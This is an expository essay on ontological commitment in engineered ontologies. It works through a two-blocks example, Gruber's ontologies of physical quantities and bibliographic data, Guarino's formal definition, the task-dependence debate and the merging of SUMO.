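# Ontological commitment in ontologies engineered for human purposes

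## What an engineered ontology is and what it commits its users to

An engineered ontology is a vocabulary of classes and relations, with definitions and axioms, that lets people and programs describe a subject in the same terms. If two hospital databases both record a "fracture", an ontology can specify whether the word covers a bone that has healed. By the late 1990s the technique had spread well beyond AI research. *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) lists medicine, mechanical engineering, electronic commerce and law among the applications of ontologies. Domain ontologies cover one subject, such as diseases or units of measure. Upper ontologies supply only the most general categories, such as object and process, and the classes in domain ontologies fall under these categories.

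The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Philosophers also use "an ontology" to mean a particular system of categories, such as Aristotle's, which stays the same whatever language describes it. In computer science, an ontology is an artifact written in particular words, and Guarino uses "conceptualization" for the view of the world those words express. An English ontology and an Italian one can therefore share a conceptualization. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, gave the much-quoted definition of an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where a conceptualization is a simplified view of the world that we want to represent for some purpose.

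Anyone who adopts the vocabulary takes on some of that purpose. They have to treat certain things as existing and certain distinctions as worth drawing. This is usually called ontological commitment, a term that philosophers and engineers have used in at least three different senses.

### A vocabulary for two blocks

Take a table with two wooden blocks on it and a program that steers a robot arm. Slimani (2015), in *A Study Investigating Typical Concepts and Guidelines for Ontology Building*, lists the usual components of an ontology as classes, relations, functions, axioms and instances, and the blocks need all of these except functions. The class is Block. The instances are the two blocks, a and b. The relation is above, where above(x, y) means that x rests on y, either directly or through other blocks. Two axioms, logical statements that limit how anyone may interpret the terms, go with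 it:

- Nothing is above itself: ∀x ¬above(x, x).
- If one thing is above another, the second is not above the first: ∀x ∀y (above(x, y) → ¬above(y, x)).

The arm can lift a block only if nothing rests on it, so the designers define a block as clear if and only if nothing is above it. This definition is complete, so a reader who understands "above" could do without the word "clear". "Above" is a primitive term, which means it has no definition, and its meaning depends partly on the English gloss and on what the reader already knows about piles of things.

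The statement that a is above b describes how the blocks are arranged at the moment, so Guarino would put it outside the ontology, in the rest of the knowledge base. The ontology contains only what its users take to be true in every arrangement.

### Three accounts of commitment

The oldest account comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine and concerns theories of any kind. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, asked how two people who disagree about what exists can state their disagreement, and proposed a test that each could apply to the other's sentences. A theory commits its holders to exactly those things that must be among the values of its variables, the "something" and "everything" of logic, for its statements to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but neither doghood nor whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires species, which are abstract,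 at least until somebody finds a paraphrase that avoids them. Using a name creates no commitment, because the sentence can be rephrased without it. We can deny that Pegasus exists, for example, by saying that "nothing is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured". Quine added that the test shows only what a theory requires, and that "what there is is another question".

By this test, accepting the two axioms about blocks does not commit anyone to the existence of blocks, because both axioms hold in an empty room. Accepting the statement that a is a block does. Suppose the designers then add an axiom that every block is above something. In any finite pile where "above" never runs in a circle, the lowest block must now be above something that is not a block, so users who describe such a pile are also committed to another kind of thing, such as a table.

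However, Quine's test leaves out much of what engineers care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* separates a theory's ontological commitments, roughly the things that must exist for it to be true, from its ideological ones, the concepts it can express. Choosing to record which block is higher but not which is redder adds no entity to the world, so by Quine's standard the choice is ideological, but it may be the most consequential choice in an engineered ontology.

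Gruber, who worked at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, wanted programs written by different people, with different internal designs, to be able to exchange knowledge. He therefore defines commitment by behaviour. An agent, which may be a program or a database server, commits to an ontology if its observable actions, such as its responses when a client tells it something or asks it something, are consistent with the definitions. A program breaks the commitment if it answers that block a is above block b and then, with no block moved, that b is above a, but it keeps the commitment if it answers "unknown" both times. Gruber's formula is that commitment guarantees consistency but not completeness. Each program may hold knowledge that the others lack, and none has to answer every question that the vocabulary can express. In a shorter note, *What is an Ontology?*, Gruber describes the commitment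 as an agreement to use a vocabulary consistently, and insists that the important thing about an ontology is what it is for.

Consistency doesn't guarantee useful answers, though. If one programmer takes above(x, y) to mean that x is heavier than y, the program will never contradict either axiom, but its answers will be useless to the robot arm.

Guarino tries to capture the meaning that this programmer missed. He treats the meaning of a relation as a rule that gives, for every possible arrangement of things, the list of which things stand in that relation. He was responding to an AI textbook by Genesereth and Nilsson, which defined a conceptualization as a domain together with a set of relations on it, where each relation is just a list of which things stand in it. Guarino objected that, on this definition, moving a block changes the conceptualization, although nobody has changed their mind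 about what "above" means.

### Guarino's definition in symbols

The table sets out the definition, with V cut down to two names and one predicate and the possible arrangements of the blocks to three.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| D | the domain, the things under discussion | a and b |
| W | the possible worlds, every complete state that the domain could be in | side by side; a on b; b on a |
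| ρ : W → 2^(Dⁿ) | a conceptual relation with n places: a function that picks out, for each world, the set of n-tuples of things that stand in the relation there | above: the empty set; {(a, b)}; {(b, a)} |
| ℜ | the set of conceptual relations | above, alone |
| C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩ | the conceptualization | the three rows for D, W and ℜ taken together |
| V | the vocabulary of the logical language L | the words "a", "b" and "above" |
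| ℑ : V → D ∪ ℜ | the function that gives each name a thing and each predicate a conceptual relation | "a" to block a, "b" to block b, "above" to the relation above |
| K = ⟨C, ℑ⟩ | the ontological commitment of L | the conceptualization plus the links from words to it |

The commitment K maps words to a conceptualization and singles out certain interpretations as the intended models. An intended model gives every name its proper bearer and every predicate the list it has in some world, which must be the same world for all predicates. The version in the conference proceedings has an error on this point, which Guarino's amended text corrects. An ontology is a set of axioms whose models, the interpretations that make all the axioms true, approximate the intended models as well as possible.

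An example with two blocks illustrates the approximation. The blocks form four ordered pairs: (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b). An interpretation of "above" is any subset of these pairs, so with the names held fixed there are 2⁴ = 16 interpretations, most of which match no possible arrangement of the blocks. The axiom that nothing is above itself rules out (a, a) and (b, b), which leaves 2² = 4 interpretations: neither block is above the other, a is above b, b is above a, or each is above the other. The asymmetry axiom removes the last of these and leaves three, one for each possible arrangement. Asymmetry alone would leave the same three, since a thing above itself would violate it. In this sense, a stronger commitment allows fewer interpretations.

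Three is also the right number of models, and a designer can end up with too many or too few. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) call an ontology incomplete if it admits models that nobody intended, as the irreflexive version does with its fourth interpretation, and unsound if it excludes models that somebody did intend. If the designers of the blocks vocabulary added that one block is always above another, they would be left with two models and would lose the case where the blocks stand side by side. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider unsoundness the more serious fault because it allows inferences that are false in the conceptualization, so the program could now deduce that one of the blocks is always out of the arm's reach. They regard incompleteness as normal, and adding a third block shows why. Three blocks allow 512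 interpretations of "above", and asymmetry still leaves 27, including two in which the blocks form a circle, each above the next. The designers need a further axiom, that if one block is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. This leaves 19 interpretations, all of which can be built with real blocks.

Even a perfect count does not fix the meaning of "above". "Heavier than" has the same three possible lists over two blocks, so the set of intended models does not show whether a programmer understood "above" correctly. Guarino concedes that a set of intended models is "only a weak characterization" of a conceptualization. It excludes some absurd readings but does not determine the meaning. He suggests a richer domain as one remedy. If the ontology includes locations as well as blocks, its designers can derive "above" from the blocks' locations, which rules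 out "heavier than" as a reading.

Neuhaus's *On the Definition of 'Ontology'* raises harder objections to a later version of the definition, which Guarino published with Oberle and Staab in 2009. The domain D is the same in every intended model. This is harmless for two blocks on a table, and the counting above depends on it. For an ontology of subway systems, it means that D must contain every possible passenger, past, future and merely imaginable, and that every intended model contains exactly the same number of entities, a number about which no subway ontologist has any opinion. Neuhaus also points out that if an ontology's models must approximate the intended ones "as well as possible", then improving it by adding an axiom during debugging would prove that the earlier version was not an ontology. And nobody who designs a subway vocabulary has all possible subways in mind. These objections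 seem right, and they damage the claim that conceptualizations literally are such structures. They do less damage to the definition's best use, which is to test axioms by fixing a small domain, writing down what was meant, and checking which models the axioms allow.

Gruber and Guarino appear to give opposite advice. One of Gruber's design criteria is to require as little commitment as the purpose allows, by choosing the weakest theory, the one with the most models. Guarino's ideal ontology has no models beyond the intended ones. Gruber's answer is to decide first which distinctions are worth making and then define those as tightly as possible. Guarino accepts that a coarse ontology with few axioms is better for users who already agree on what the words mean, since a detailed one is hard to write and slow to reason with. So the disagreement is mostly about who the users are, because those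 who don't already share an understanding of the words need more axioms.

### Choosing what to attend to

The choice to include "above" in the blocks vocabulary and leave out "redder than" comes before any axiom. The AI researchers Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) treat this kind of choice as central in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* They argue that every representation leaves something out, because the only completely accurate representation of a thing is the thing itself. Selecting a representation therefore means deciding what to see, and they compare the commitments this involves to strong glasses, which bring part of the world into focus and blur the rest. An engineer can describe most circuits well as components joined by wires, with signals that arrive instantly. But if the behaviour of the fields inside the device matters, the engineer has to treat a resistor as an extended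 medium through which a wave travels, instead of as a discrete component.

The medical example that Davis and colleagues give shows how commitments accumulate. The diagnostic program MYCIN used rules connecting symptoms to diseases, while another, INTERNIST, matched the patient against prototypes of diseases. INTERNIST's builders made one commitment by using prototypes and a second by arranging the diseases mainly by organ system, with "liver disease" and "kidney disease" near the top. The third was their choice of which conditions to list as diseases. Davis and colleagues ask which of alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome should count as diseases, meaning abnormal states that require a cure, and observe that physicians argue about such cases whether or not anyone is building a program. A theorem prover can't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the people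 who write the list believe a cure is for.

In a footnote, Davis and colleagues admit that "ontological commitment" is not quite the right phrase for what they mean, because they are writing about how to view the world, and ontology is strictly about what exists in it. They suggest that the phrase could still fit, because the world that a representation captures may be the one in the mind of a human observer, such as a physician or an engineer. If so, an ontology of diseases is in part an ontology of what physicians think about, even if none of its definitions mentions a physician.

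Designers usually state an ontology's purpose as a set of competency questions, which the finished ontology has to be able to answer. For the blocks, one would be "Which blocks can the arm lift now?", which explains why the vocabulary includes "clear" but not colour. The practice comes from business modelling at the University of Toronto. Grüninger and Fox (1995), in *The Role of Competency Questions in Enterprise Engineering*, wanted a model of a company that could answer questions such as what happens to orders if the firm buys another machine, or if one task runs ahead of schedule and another behind. They required axioms that were necessary and sufficient to represent and solve the questions. They stated theorems to this effect, including one that the axioms, together with a full record of which actions occurred and when, determine the cost of every activity at every moment. They claimed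 that the proofs fail if any axiom is removed. The university's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* starts with scenarios, then moves to informal questions, the terms, the questions restated in logic, and finally the constraints on the terms.

Later practice is looser. Keet and Khan, in *Characterising Competency Questions for Ontologies*, sort competency questions into five types, of which two matter most here. A scoping question, such as "Which animals are endangered?", marks out the subject, and the ontology need not be able to answer it. A validation question tests the ontology. "Which plant parts do warthogs eat?" fails unless the ontology has classes for warthogs and plant parts, a relation of eating, and an axiom that connects them. According to *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), a paper on auditing structured data, practitioners in a survey of 63 use competency questions mainly to set the scope and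 evaluate the result, but ontologists seldom publish the questions with the ontology. An outsider who reads every axiom may therefore still have to guess which questions the designers were trying to answer. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) adds that there are no clear, objective criteria for judging whether a set of questions reflects what the users wanted.

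The guess matters more when the reader is a machine that has to carry out a task. A task language is a formal or controlled language in which people state goals, constraints and permitted steps to a machine, and its vocabulary is an engineered ontology or rests on one. Slimani distinguishes task commitments from domain commitments. For example, an ontology for diagnosis contains observations, hypotheses and causes because diagnosing requires them. Restricted AI means a system meant to reason only about a limited domain. Some proposals also exclude any human model, which is an internal representation that lets the system predict what people believe, want or do. Such a system still has to interpret the terms in its tasks. To follow an order to put block a on block b, it needs to represent blocks and a relation between them. If the order is to stack the blocks neatly, it also needs some idea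 of what people find neat, which is the kind of information about people that its designer may have wanted to exclude.

### Four questions to put to an ontology

An engineered ontology commits its users to whatever must exist for the statements made in its vocabulary to be true. Quine's test identifies these commitments if it is applied to the axioms and not to the list of names. For example, the blocks vocabulary needed a table only after someone added the axiom that every block is above something.

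Published competency questions would show directly whose purpose determined an ontology's distinctions. Without them, the evidence lies in which terms the designers defined tightly, left primitive or omitted. For example, an ontology of blocks includes the term "Clear" because someone wanted blocks lifted.

Some definitions in an engineered ontology mention people explicitly, as a definition of "medicine" probably must. A definition can also depend on people indirectly, through a word like "disease" or "neatly" that nobody can apply without knowing what people want, or through an English gloss that only a person with the right background will read as the designers meant it.

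For two blocks, the reduction in the count from 16 to 3 is a proof about the axioms, but it isn't evidence that the ontology does what its designers say in practice. Testing whether two programmers who read the gloss would use "above" in the same way would require giving them the blocks and comparing their answers.

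## Gruber's ontology of physical quantities

Gruber's main example of a shared vocabulary describes physical quantities, such as 3 metres or 80 kilometres per hour. He and Greg Olsen developed it so that engineering tools built by different people could exchange mathematical models of devices, whereas the blocks vocabulary had to serve only one program. An engineer who reads f = kx + c in a textbook works out from the context which letters are constants, whether they stand for plain numbers or for forces and lengths, whether anything changes over time, and which units the author assumed. Programs that exchange such equations need all of this stated explicitly.

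Gruber presented the work at a workshop in Padua in 1993, and a journal published it in 1995. He goes through three versions of a definition of "physical quantity", and the first two contain mistakes that a competent programmer could easily make.

### Five criteria

Gruber regards an ontology as a designed object and wants to judge it by its purpose, not by "a priori notions of naturalness or Truth". He proposes five criteria for ontologies that programs will share.

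Clarity requires that definitions convey the intended meaning and be objective. People may want a term for social or computational reasons, but its definition should not depend on that context. Where possible, designers should write definitions in logic, with necessary and sufficient conditions, and they should explain every term in ordinary language as well. Coherence requires that whatever follows from the axioms agrees with the definitions, including the informal ones, so an ontology is incoherent if one of its theorems contradicts an example in its documentation. Extendibility means that users can define new terms for special purposes without revising the existing definitions.

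The other two criteria are minimal encoding bias and minimal ontological commitment. Encoding bias occurs when designers choose a representation purely because it is convenient to write down or program. It matters because programs that share an ontology may store their data in different ways. Minimal ontological commitment means using the weakest theory that will serve, which leaves users free to add their own claims. This seems to conflict with extendibility, since an ontology for many tasks would appear to need many terms. Gruber answers that a very general theory can be enough if it gives users the means to define the other terms they need.

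None of the five criteria assesses whether the ontology is a good theory of its subject. Gruber mentions a colleague, Simmons, who had formalized theories of objects for a language-processing project called LILOG. Simmons concluded that criteria of this kind matter less than the validity of the theory. Gruber replies that an ontology for processing language has to account for the distinctions found in language, whereas his own ontologies only have to let programs share knowledge. But he concedes that an ontology is no more useful than the theory it represents.

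### A number and a unit

Gruber presents his first version in order to criticize it. In this version, a physical quantity is anything that has a magnitude, which is a double-precision number, and a unit, which is the metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela. The definition is an if-and-only-if, so every such pair of a number and a unit also determines a quantity.

Double precision stores a number in 64 bits and cannot represent one tenth exactly, so by this definition no length is exactly a tenth of a metre. This restriction comes from how computers store numbers rather than from anything about lengths, which makes it a clear case of encoding bias. Gruber instead requires a real number and accepts that every program will approximate it. He finds the same fault, less obviously, in the closed list of units, because what engineers mean by a quantity does not depend on any particular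 set of units. The list also prevents extension. It includes neither kilometres per hour nor metres per second, so a speed of 80 kilometres per hour does not count as a physical quantity.

The second version replaces the list with a class, unit of measure, and lets users build new units by multiplying existing ones and raising them to powers. The axioms make multiplication commutative and associative, and powers follow the usual laws, such as uʳ · uˢ = uʳ⁺ˢ. Metres per second, for example, is metre · second⁻¹. Gruber also leaves the definition of magnitude open. Every real number is a magnitude, but the axioms do not rule out other magnitudes, so separate ontologies can later add vectors and tensors. A program that handles only single numbers can ignore those ontologies. Gruber wants to keep its commitments few because he assumes that more commitments require a more complex program.

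A quantity is still a pair of a number and a unit, though. Now that users can define the foot and the yard, an unwelcome theorem follows:

1. The unit of 6 feet is the foot.
2. The unit of 2 yards is the yard.
3. The foot is not the yard.
4. A quantity has only one unit, so 6 feet and 2 yards are different quantities.

The proof is valid, and the axioms do not contradict one another. But the conclusion is false of lengths as engineers think of them, so Gruber calls the second version incoherent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller would call it unsound, because it excludes the interpretation the designers intended. The first version had the same fault, but it did not show because the seven units on the closed list measure seven different things, so no length could have descriptions in two different units.

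In a footnote, Gruber adds that no mechanical procedure can verify that an ontology is coherent with its conceptualization. A theorem prover can derive that 6 feet is not 2 yards, but a person has to notice that this is wrong. That person compares the theorem with what Gruber calls "lengths in the world, independent of how they are measured", so judging coherence still requires a notion of truth. The designers choose the conceptualization to suit their purpose, and the axioms must then be coherent with it. They could have kept the theorem if their purpose had been different, such as checking whether two drawings carry identical labels. "6 feet" and "2 yards" are different labels, and the second version describes such labels correctly.

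Gruber blames the mistake on the habits of object-oriented programming, where an object is a collection of stored values. In his third version, magnitude takes two arguments, a quantity and a unit. If q is the length of a plank, then magnitude(q, foot) = 6 and magnitude(q, yard) = 2 can both be true, because the unit is no longer part of the quantity. Gruber and Olsen later made units and real numbers kinds of quantity too. They then no longer needed a special function to build quantities, since 3 metres is 3 multiplied by a metre.

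### Dimensions and conversion

Nothing in the third version so far prevents a program from asking for the length of the plank in seconds. To rule this out, Gruber adds physical dimensions, such as length, time and velocity. Every unit has exactly one dimension and so does every quantity, and a further condition links the two:

- If magnitude(q, u) has a value, then the dimension of q is the dimension of u.

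Gruber maintains that this makes the ontology clearer "without changing the ontological commitment", because everybody already knew that lengths are not measured in seconds. The claim fails Quine's test, since anyone who accepts that the metre is a unit must now also accept that there are dimensions. It is also hard to reconcile with Gruber's own advice to choose the theory with the most models, since a new constraint removes models. To defend the claim, he would have to argue that the constraint removes only interpretations that no engineer ever had in mind. On that reading, commitment is what users have to agree to beyond what they already believe, so an axiom that adds no commitment for engineers might add some for other people.

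He does accept that his last axiom raises the commitment:

- If q and u have the same dimension, then magnitude(q, u) has a value.

This condition guarantees that every sensible question has an answer, while the earlier one only restricted which questions make sense. If a quantity has a magnitude in one unit, it has a magnitude in every other unit of the same dimension. A plank measured only in feet also has a length in metres, in light years, and in any unit of length defined in the future. In return for this commitment, users get unit conversion, since programs can use the vocabulary to query the magnitude in any of these units.

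The axiom guarantees that the number exists but does not supply it. A program also needs definitions of the units to calculate it, such as that a yard is three feet. Gruber keeps these definitions in separate ontologies, one for each system of units. His colleague Yves Peligry wrote a program that reads them, works out whether they are sufficient to convert one unit into another, and answers requests from other programs. Two programs that use different systems of units therefore need to share only the core theory. Either one can recognize that a length has some value in an unfamiliar unit and leave the calculation to Peligry's program.

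Gruber's ontology sorts quantities by dimension, and its axioms do not distinguish torque from energy, since both have the dimension mass × length² ÷ time². A program using the ontology could therefore compare the torque on a bolt with the heat in a cup of tea. This is harmless in a program that converts units, but the designers of a program meant to catch engineers' mistakes would have to add the missing distinction.

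### What makes something a unit

The class of units is a primitive term, with no complete definition in any of the versions. In another footnote, Gruber distinguishes two kinds of primitive. Some are incomplete only because the designers left them open. The designers could complete the definition of "magnitude", for example, by declaring that magnitudes are exactly the real numbers. Others, such as "unit of measure", must get their meaning from human interpretation. Gruber writes that the metre is a unit "purely by convention".

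The axioms support his claim. If somebody reads "unit of measure" as "currency" and fixes the exchange rates, every sum of money has a magnitude in dollars and another in yen, all currencies share one dimension, and the two conditions on magnitude hold. Only the word "physical", the documentation and the reader's prior knowledge of measurement exclude this reading. In the same way, "heavier than" satisfied the axioms for "above".

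Careless naming causes problems because so much depends on human readers. Benjamins and Gómez Pérez, in *Knowledge-System Technology*, a survey of reusable components for knowledge-based programs, criticize an ontology of standard units from the same engineering work. One unit is named Milli-Amp and another Nano-Ampere, and the definitions of the ampere and the metre follow different patterns although both are standard units. These inconsistencies don't affect any proof, but they make it harder for the next engineer to understand the ontology and add a unit to it.

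A program can convert feet to yards without representing why people adopted either unit. It needs only the ratio, which people can settle once and write down. So the term "unit of measure" depends on human convention, but a program can use it without a model of the humans. The word "neatly", in the order to stack the blocks neatly, is harder to handle this way because there is no agreed table to copy its meaning from.

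### Authors, publishers and calendars

Gruber's second example is an ontology for bibliographic data, such as a library catalogue or a paper's reference list. He wanted it to support translating between databases, formatting references in different styles, and searching over a network. He applies the same five criteria, but here they lead him to include things he excluded from the ontology of quantities.

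A reference, in this ontology, is a description of a publication and not the publication itself. Behind the references stand documents, the authors who create them, the publishers, and the points in time at which the documents appear. The year in a reference comes from a chain of three functions:

year(reference) = calendar year(publication date(document(reference)))

The publication date is a point in historical time, the same for all observers. The calendar year is a whole number counted from the origin of the Christian calendar.

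A database stores only names, titles and numbers, so Gruber asks why its users should commit to authors and points in time. One reason is error checking. References to two papers in the same edited collection should give the same publisher and year, but designers can state this as an axiom only if the vocabulary includes the collection as well as the references. Another reason is precision. One reference may date an article to 1993 and another to March 1993, and a program can recognize that they agree if both describe the same point in time. Requiring a day, month and year for every date would demand information that many databases do not have, which Gruber also counts as encoding bias.

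Conversely, Gruber asks why the ontology should include the names and numbers at all. He answers that names and years are part of what a bibliography is about. Employee numbers, by contrast, belong to the personnel database that assigns them, so an ontology of employees should not define employees by those numbers. Gruber revised an early version to allow for pen names, because a pen name is the author's official name on the publication, not an artifact of particular software. He still distinguishes the name from the person: "Names don't write; authors do!" He likewise includes the calendar because it is a convention that belongs to the practice of citing. Since the ontology separates the year from the point in time, a program that works with the Chinese calendar can read the date and convert it. Users can also add a function for publications dated "Summer 1993" without changing the rest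 of the ontology.

So whether a convention counts as encoding bias depends on the domain. A list of seven units is a bias in an ontology of quantities, while a count of years from the Christian origin is part of the subject in an ontology of references. The strength of the theory also depends on the domain. In physics, quantities, units and dimensions are so tightly related that Gruber can define most of the terms by axioms. Bibliographic practice is looser. An axiom requiring every author to have one permanent, unique name would have been false, and it was unnecessary for the programs.

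The second ontology also represents people much more explicitly, with classes for authors, who are "people or other agents", and for publishers. A program can still use the ontology to format a reference without predicting what any author believes or wants.

### One metre and 39.37 inches

Gruber's second version, with its pairs of numbers and units, survived in the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a general-purpose upper ontology built from earlier ones. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (Niles and Pease, 2001) describes a physical quantity in SUMO as a complex of a number and a particular unit. Niles and Pease state that one metre and 39.37 inches are therefore distinct quantities, which two conversion axioms show to be equivalent.

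In SUMO, Niles and Pease use "quantity" for something closer to a measurement as a person would write it down, so quantities can differ while the length stays the same. Gruber would have called this incoherent, but that objection applies only if "quantity" means a length in the world. SUMO also classes quantities as abstract things, which have no position in space or time, whereas Gruber treats a quantity as the extent of some property in the world.

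The choice affects what programs can infer. In Gruber's third version, 6 feet and 2 yards are the same thing, so it follows by logic alone that whatever is true of one is true of the other. If they are distinct but equivalent, the designers have to specify which statements carry over from one to the other. Without that specification, a program could not apply a rule that the clearance under a bridge is 2 yards to a lorry whose height is recorded in feet.

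Strict identity also has a weakness, because a rounding error can lead to a contradiction. An inch is now exactly 2.54 centimetres, so 39.37 inches is about two thousandths of a millimetre short of a metre. If one source equates a metre with 39.37 inches and another uses the exact figure, a program using Gruber's axioms could prove that the same length is both 1 metre and 0.999998 metres. This is a contradiction, since a length has only one magnitude in metres, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the two quantities are only equivalent, the same mistake produces a slightly wrong equivalence and need not cause further errors.

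A recent engineering ontology also keeps the unit inside the quantity, for a reason that Gruber did not have. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *TOTEN*, wanted to prepare technical texts in Brazilian Portuguese for language models, which split text into fragments and may break up a number or separate it from its unit. A representation that dropped the unit would lose part of the original text. In their ontology, a physical quantity consists of a value, a unit and a list of seven whole numbers giving the powers of the seven basic dimensions. A program may add two quantities only if their lists match. The facts about dimensions come from an existing software library, Pint, rather than from the ontology.

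Using seven whole numbers for the powers is also an ontological commitment, because it excludes units with fractional powers. For example, engineers state amplifier noise in volts per square root of a hertz, and the power of time in that unit is a fraction. Gruber's vocabulary can express this unit because his axioms allow any real number as a power.

### Does knowledge depend on its task?

In each of these cases, what counted as a quantity depended on what somebody wanted to do with it. Seven years before Gruber's workshop paper, Bylander and Chandrasekaran (1986) argued in *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning* that this is true of knowledge in general, and that trying to avoid it is futile. They called it the interaction problem, meaning that the way a program represents knowledge interacts strongly with the task and with the program's inference strategy.

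In their simplest example, a program that diagnoses faults needs rules that lead from a symptom to the malfunctions that might explain it, while a program that predicts symptoms needs rules that lead from a malfunction to its symptoms. The two sets of rules express what Bylander and Chandrasekaran call the "same" knowledge, but they are not interchangeable, and combining them carelessly produces unsupported conclusions. Suppose that a program has some confidence in malfunction X. The predictive rules give it some confidence in symptom A, and the diagnostic rules then lead from A to malfunctions Y and Z, although the program has no new evidence for either.

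A more fundamental example, from medicine, concerns the classes themselves. Dubin-Johnson syndrome is a harmless hereditary disorder whose main signs, including jaundice, mimic those of cholestasis, a liver condition. Bylander and Chandrasekaran generally prefer to arrange diseases by definition, but they recommend listing this syndrome under cholestasis because the two look so similar. Their diagnostic strategy starts from general hypotheses and considers more specific ones only if the general one seems likely, so a disease listed in the wrong place might never be considered. A device designer, by contrast, needs a hierarchy of parts rather than kinds.

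From this they concluded that nobody should study the ontology of a domain before considering the tasks. They also observed that nobody studies a domain exhaustively, since it would take too long and "we humans are too lazy". Chandrasekaran (1989), in *Task-Structures, Knowledge Acquisition and Learning*, repeated their central claim that the task determines both the form of the knowledge and the strategy for using it. If he was right, one vocabulary could serve many engineering programs, as Gruber hoped, only to the extent that the programs perform similar tasks.

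Guarino gave the most direct reply in *Understanding, Building, and Using Ontologies* (1997). He relied on a distinction that Gruber also used, between the knowledge level, which describes what a program knows, and the symbol level, which describes how it stores what it knows. He granted that the interaction problem is real at the symbol level. At the knowledge level, he argued, it amounts to the almost trivial statement that different problems require different knowledge. Knowledge may be relevant to a task without being specific to it. He therefore advised designers to aim for reuse even when they have only one task in mind, because this brings them closer to the aspects of reality that do not depend on the task, "at least, in the commonsense perception of a human agent".

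Guarino's example is the concept of cost in CASNET, a medical program that ranks hypotheses by weighing the evidence for them against their cost. The designers of the method he was reviewing had marked this concept as specific to CASNET. Guarino would put the cost of making an observation in the domain ontology and the cost of a hypothesis in a separate ontology of methods, and treat CASNET's concept as a special case of both. *Roles are not classes* (van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga 1997), the designers' reply, takes up the existence of the problem at the knowledge level as one of its main points. Its title suggests a difficulty with Guarino's scheme. A disease is a hypothesis only while somebody is trying to diagnose a patient, so "hypothesis" is a role the disease plays in an activity, and it seems odd to classify the disease as a kind of hypothesis.

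Guarino's reply works better against the example of the rules than against the Dubin-Johnson syndrome. Both sets of rules rest on the same facts about which malfunctions cause which symptoms, and the direction of the arrow is a matter of encoding. For the syndrome, a designer could classify it by its definition and record its resemblance to cholestasis separately, but the vocabulary would then need a "looks like" relation, which nobody would include without diagnosis in mind. Guarino would call this mere relevance. Yet relevance decides which distinctions get into the vocabulary, and that is the larger part of the question of whose goals an ontology reflects.

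Benjamins and Gómez Pérez propose a more practical approach, which is to document the interaction. Designers would keep the domain ontology separate from the reasoning methods and state what each method assumes about the domain. For instance, the diagnostic strategy described above assumes that if a general hypothesis is false, all those beneath it are false too. A designer who knows this can check whether a hierarchy of diseases meets the condition before using it. Gruber's last axiom can serve the same purpose for unit conversion, since it specifies a condition the domain must meet for the service to work.

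According to Benjamins and Gómez Pérez, PhysSys, an ontology for modelling, simulating and designing physical systems, reuses Gruber's engineering mathematics. This shows that the vocabulary could be used beyond its first application, but it is weak evidence against the objection because the new tasks were also engineering tasks based on equations.

Chandrasekaran himself later worked on vocabularies meant for sharing. *The Ontology of Tasks and Methods*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposes an ontology of problem-solving knowledge alongside domain ontologies, so that people could share methods as well as facts. Its terms for reasoning from evidence to the best explanation include "hypothesis", "plausibility" and "degree of confidence". Chandrasekaran and his colleagues acknowledge that such an ontology is largely specific to particular goals and methods.

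## SUMO, an upper ontology merged from earlier ones

Gruber's two vocabularies each covered a single subject. In May 2000 a group of engineers, philosophers and information scientists started a mailing list to plan a vocabulary that every subject could share. The list soon had more than 150 subscribers, and in December the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved a working group to produce a Standard Upper Ontology. The group expected it to contain between 1,000 and 2,500 general terms, each defined by about ten statements. The owner of an old database could map its contents to the standard once, rather than to every other database separately.

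Ian Niles and Adam Pease, who worked for the software company Teknowledge, wrote SUMO as the proposed starting document. In July 2001 they counted 654 terms and 2,351 assertions in it, or about 3.6 assertions per term. They did not regard the work as philosophy because, as they explain in *Origins of The IEEE Standard Upper Ontology*, philosophers want to know what ultimate reality is like, while engineers want an artifact that helps different systems share information. They wanted only to supply a language in which people could state claims about the world, not to "stake claims on the nature of the world" themselves.

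### Merging the sources

Niles and Pease combined top-down and bottom-up design in a method they called "reflective equilibrium", after John Rawls's term in moral philosophy. They began with a few high-level categories and fitted new content under them piece by piece. When the two conflicted, they revised whichever was causing the problem. They removed categories that nothing lower down needed and added new ones that would simplify several lower ones. They had little faith in working only from the most general categories down, since Western philosophy had tried this for 2,500 years without producing a conclusion that most philosophers accept. Starting from specific concepts makes agreement easier, but it provides no shared structure for merging very different ontologies.

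Niles and Pease started with all the high-level content they could find that had no licensing restrictions. This included the upper ontology of the computer scientist John Sowa, another from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, James Allen's axioms about time, a formal theory of holes, and the collection on the Ontolingua server, which Gruber's old laboratory at Stanford maintained. They first translated everything into one logical notation, SUO-KIF. After this "syntactic merge", the theories could still contradict each other. Combining them into one consistent theory, the "semantic merge", was much harder.

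SUMO's developers began the semantic merge by combining Sowa's categories with Russell and Norvig's. Both sets were compact, and they overlapped a good deal. The developers then attached the remaining content, and each new piece fell into one of four cases. Some content was useful and had no counterpart yet, such as a hierarchy of numbers in which every even integer is an integer and every integer is a rational number, so they only had to find a place for it. They left out other content that seemed unsuitable for a general standard.

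In the third case, the new content duplicated something already there under another name. Niles and Pease give the example of theories of parts and wholes, which some philosophers build on "part of", some on "overlaps" and some on "connection". They say these notions are interdefinable and that axioms stated with one therefore translate easily into the others. That works for "part of" and "overlaps", because two things overlap if they share a part, but it is doubtful for "connection". A cup on a saucer touches it without sharing any part, and "part of" alone gives no way to express touching.

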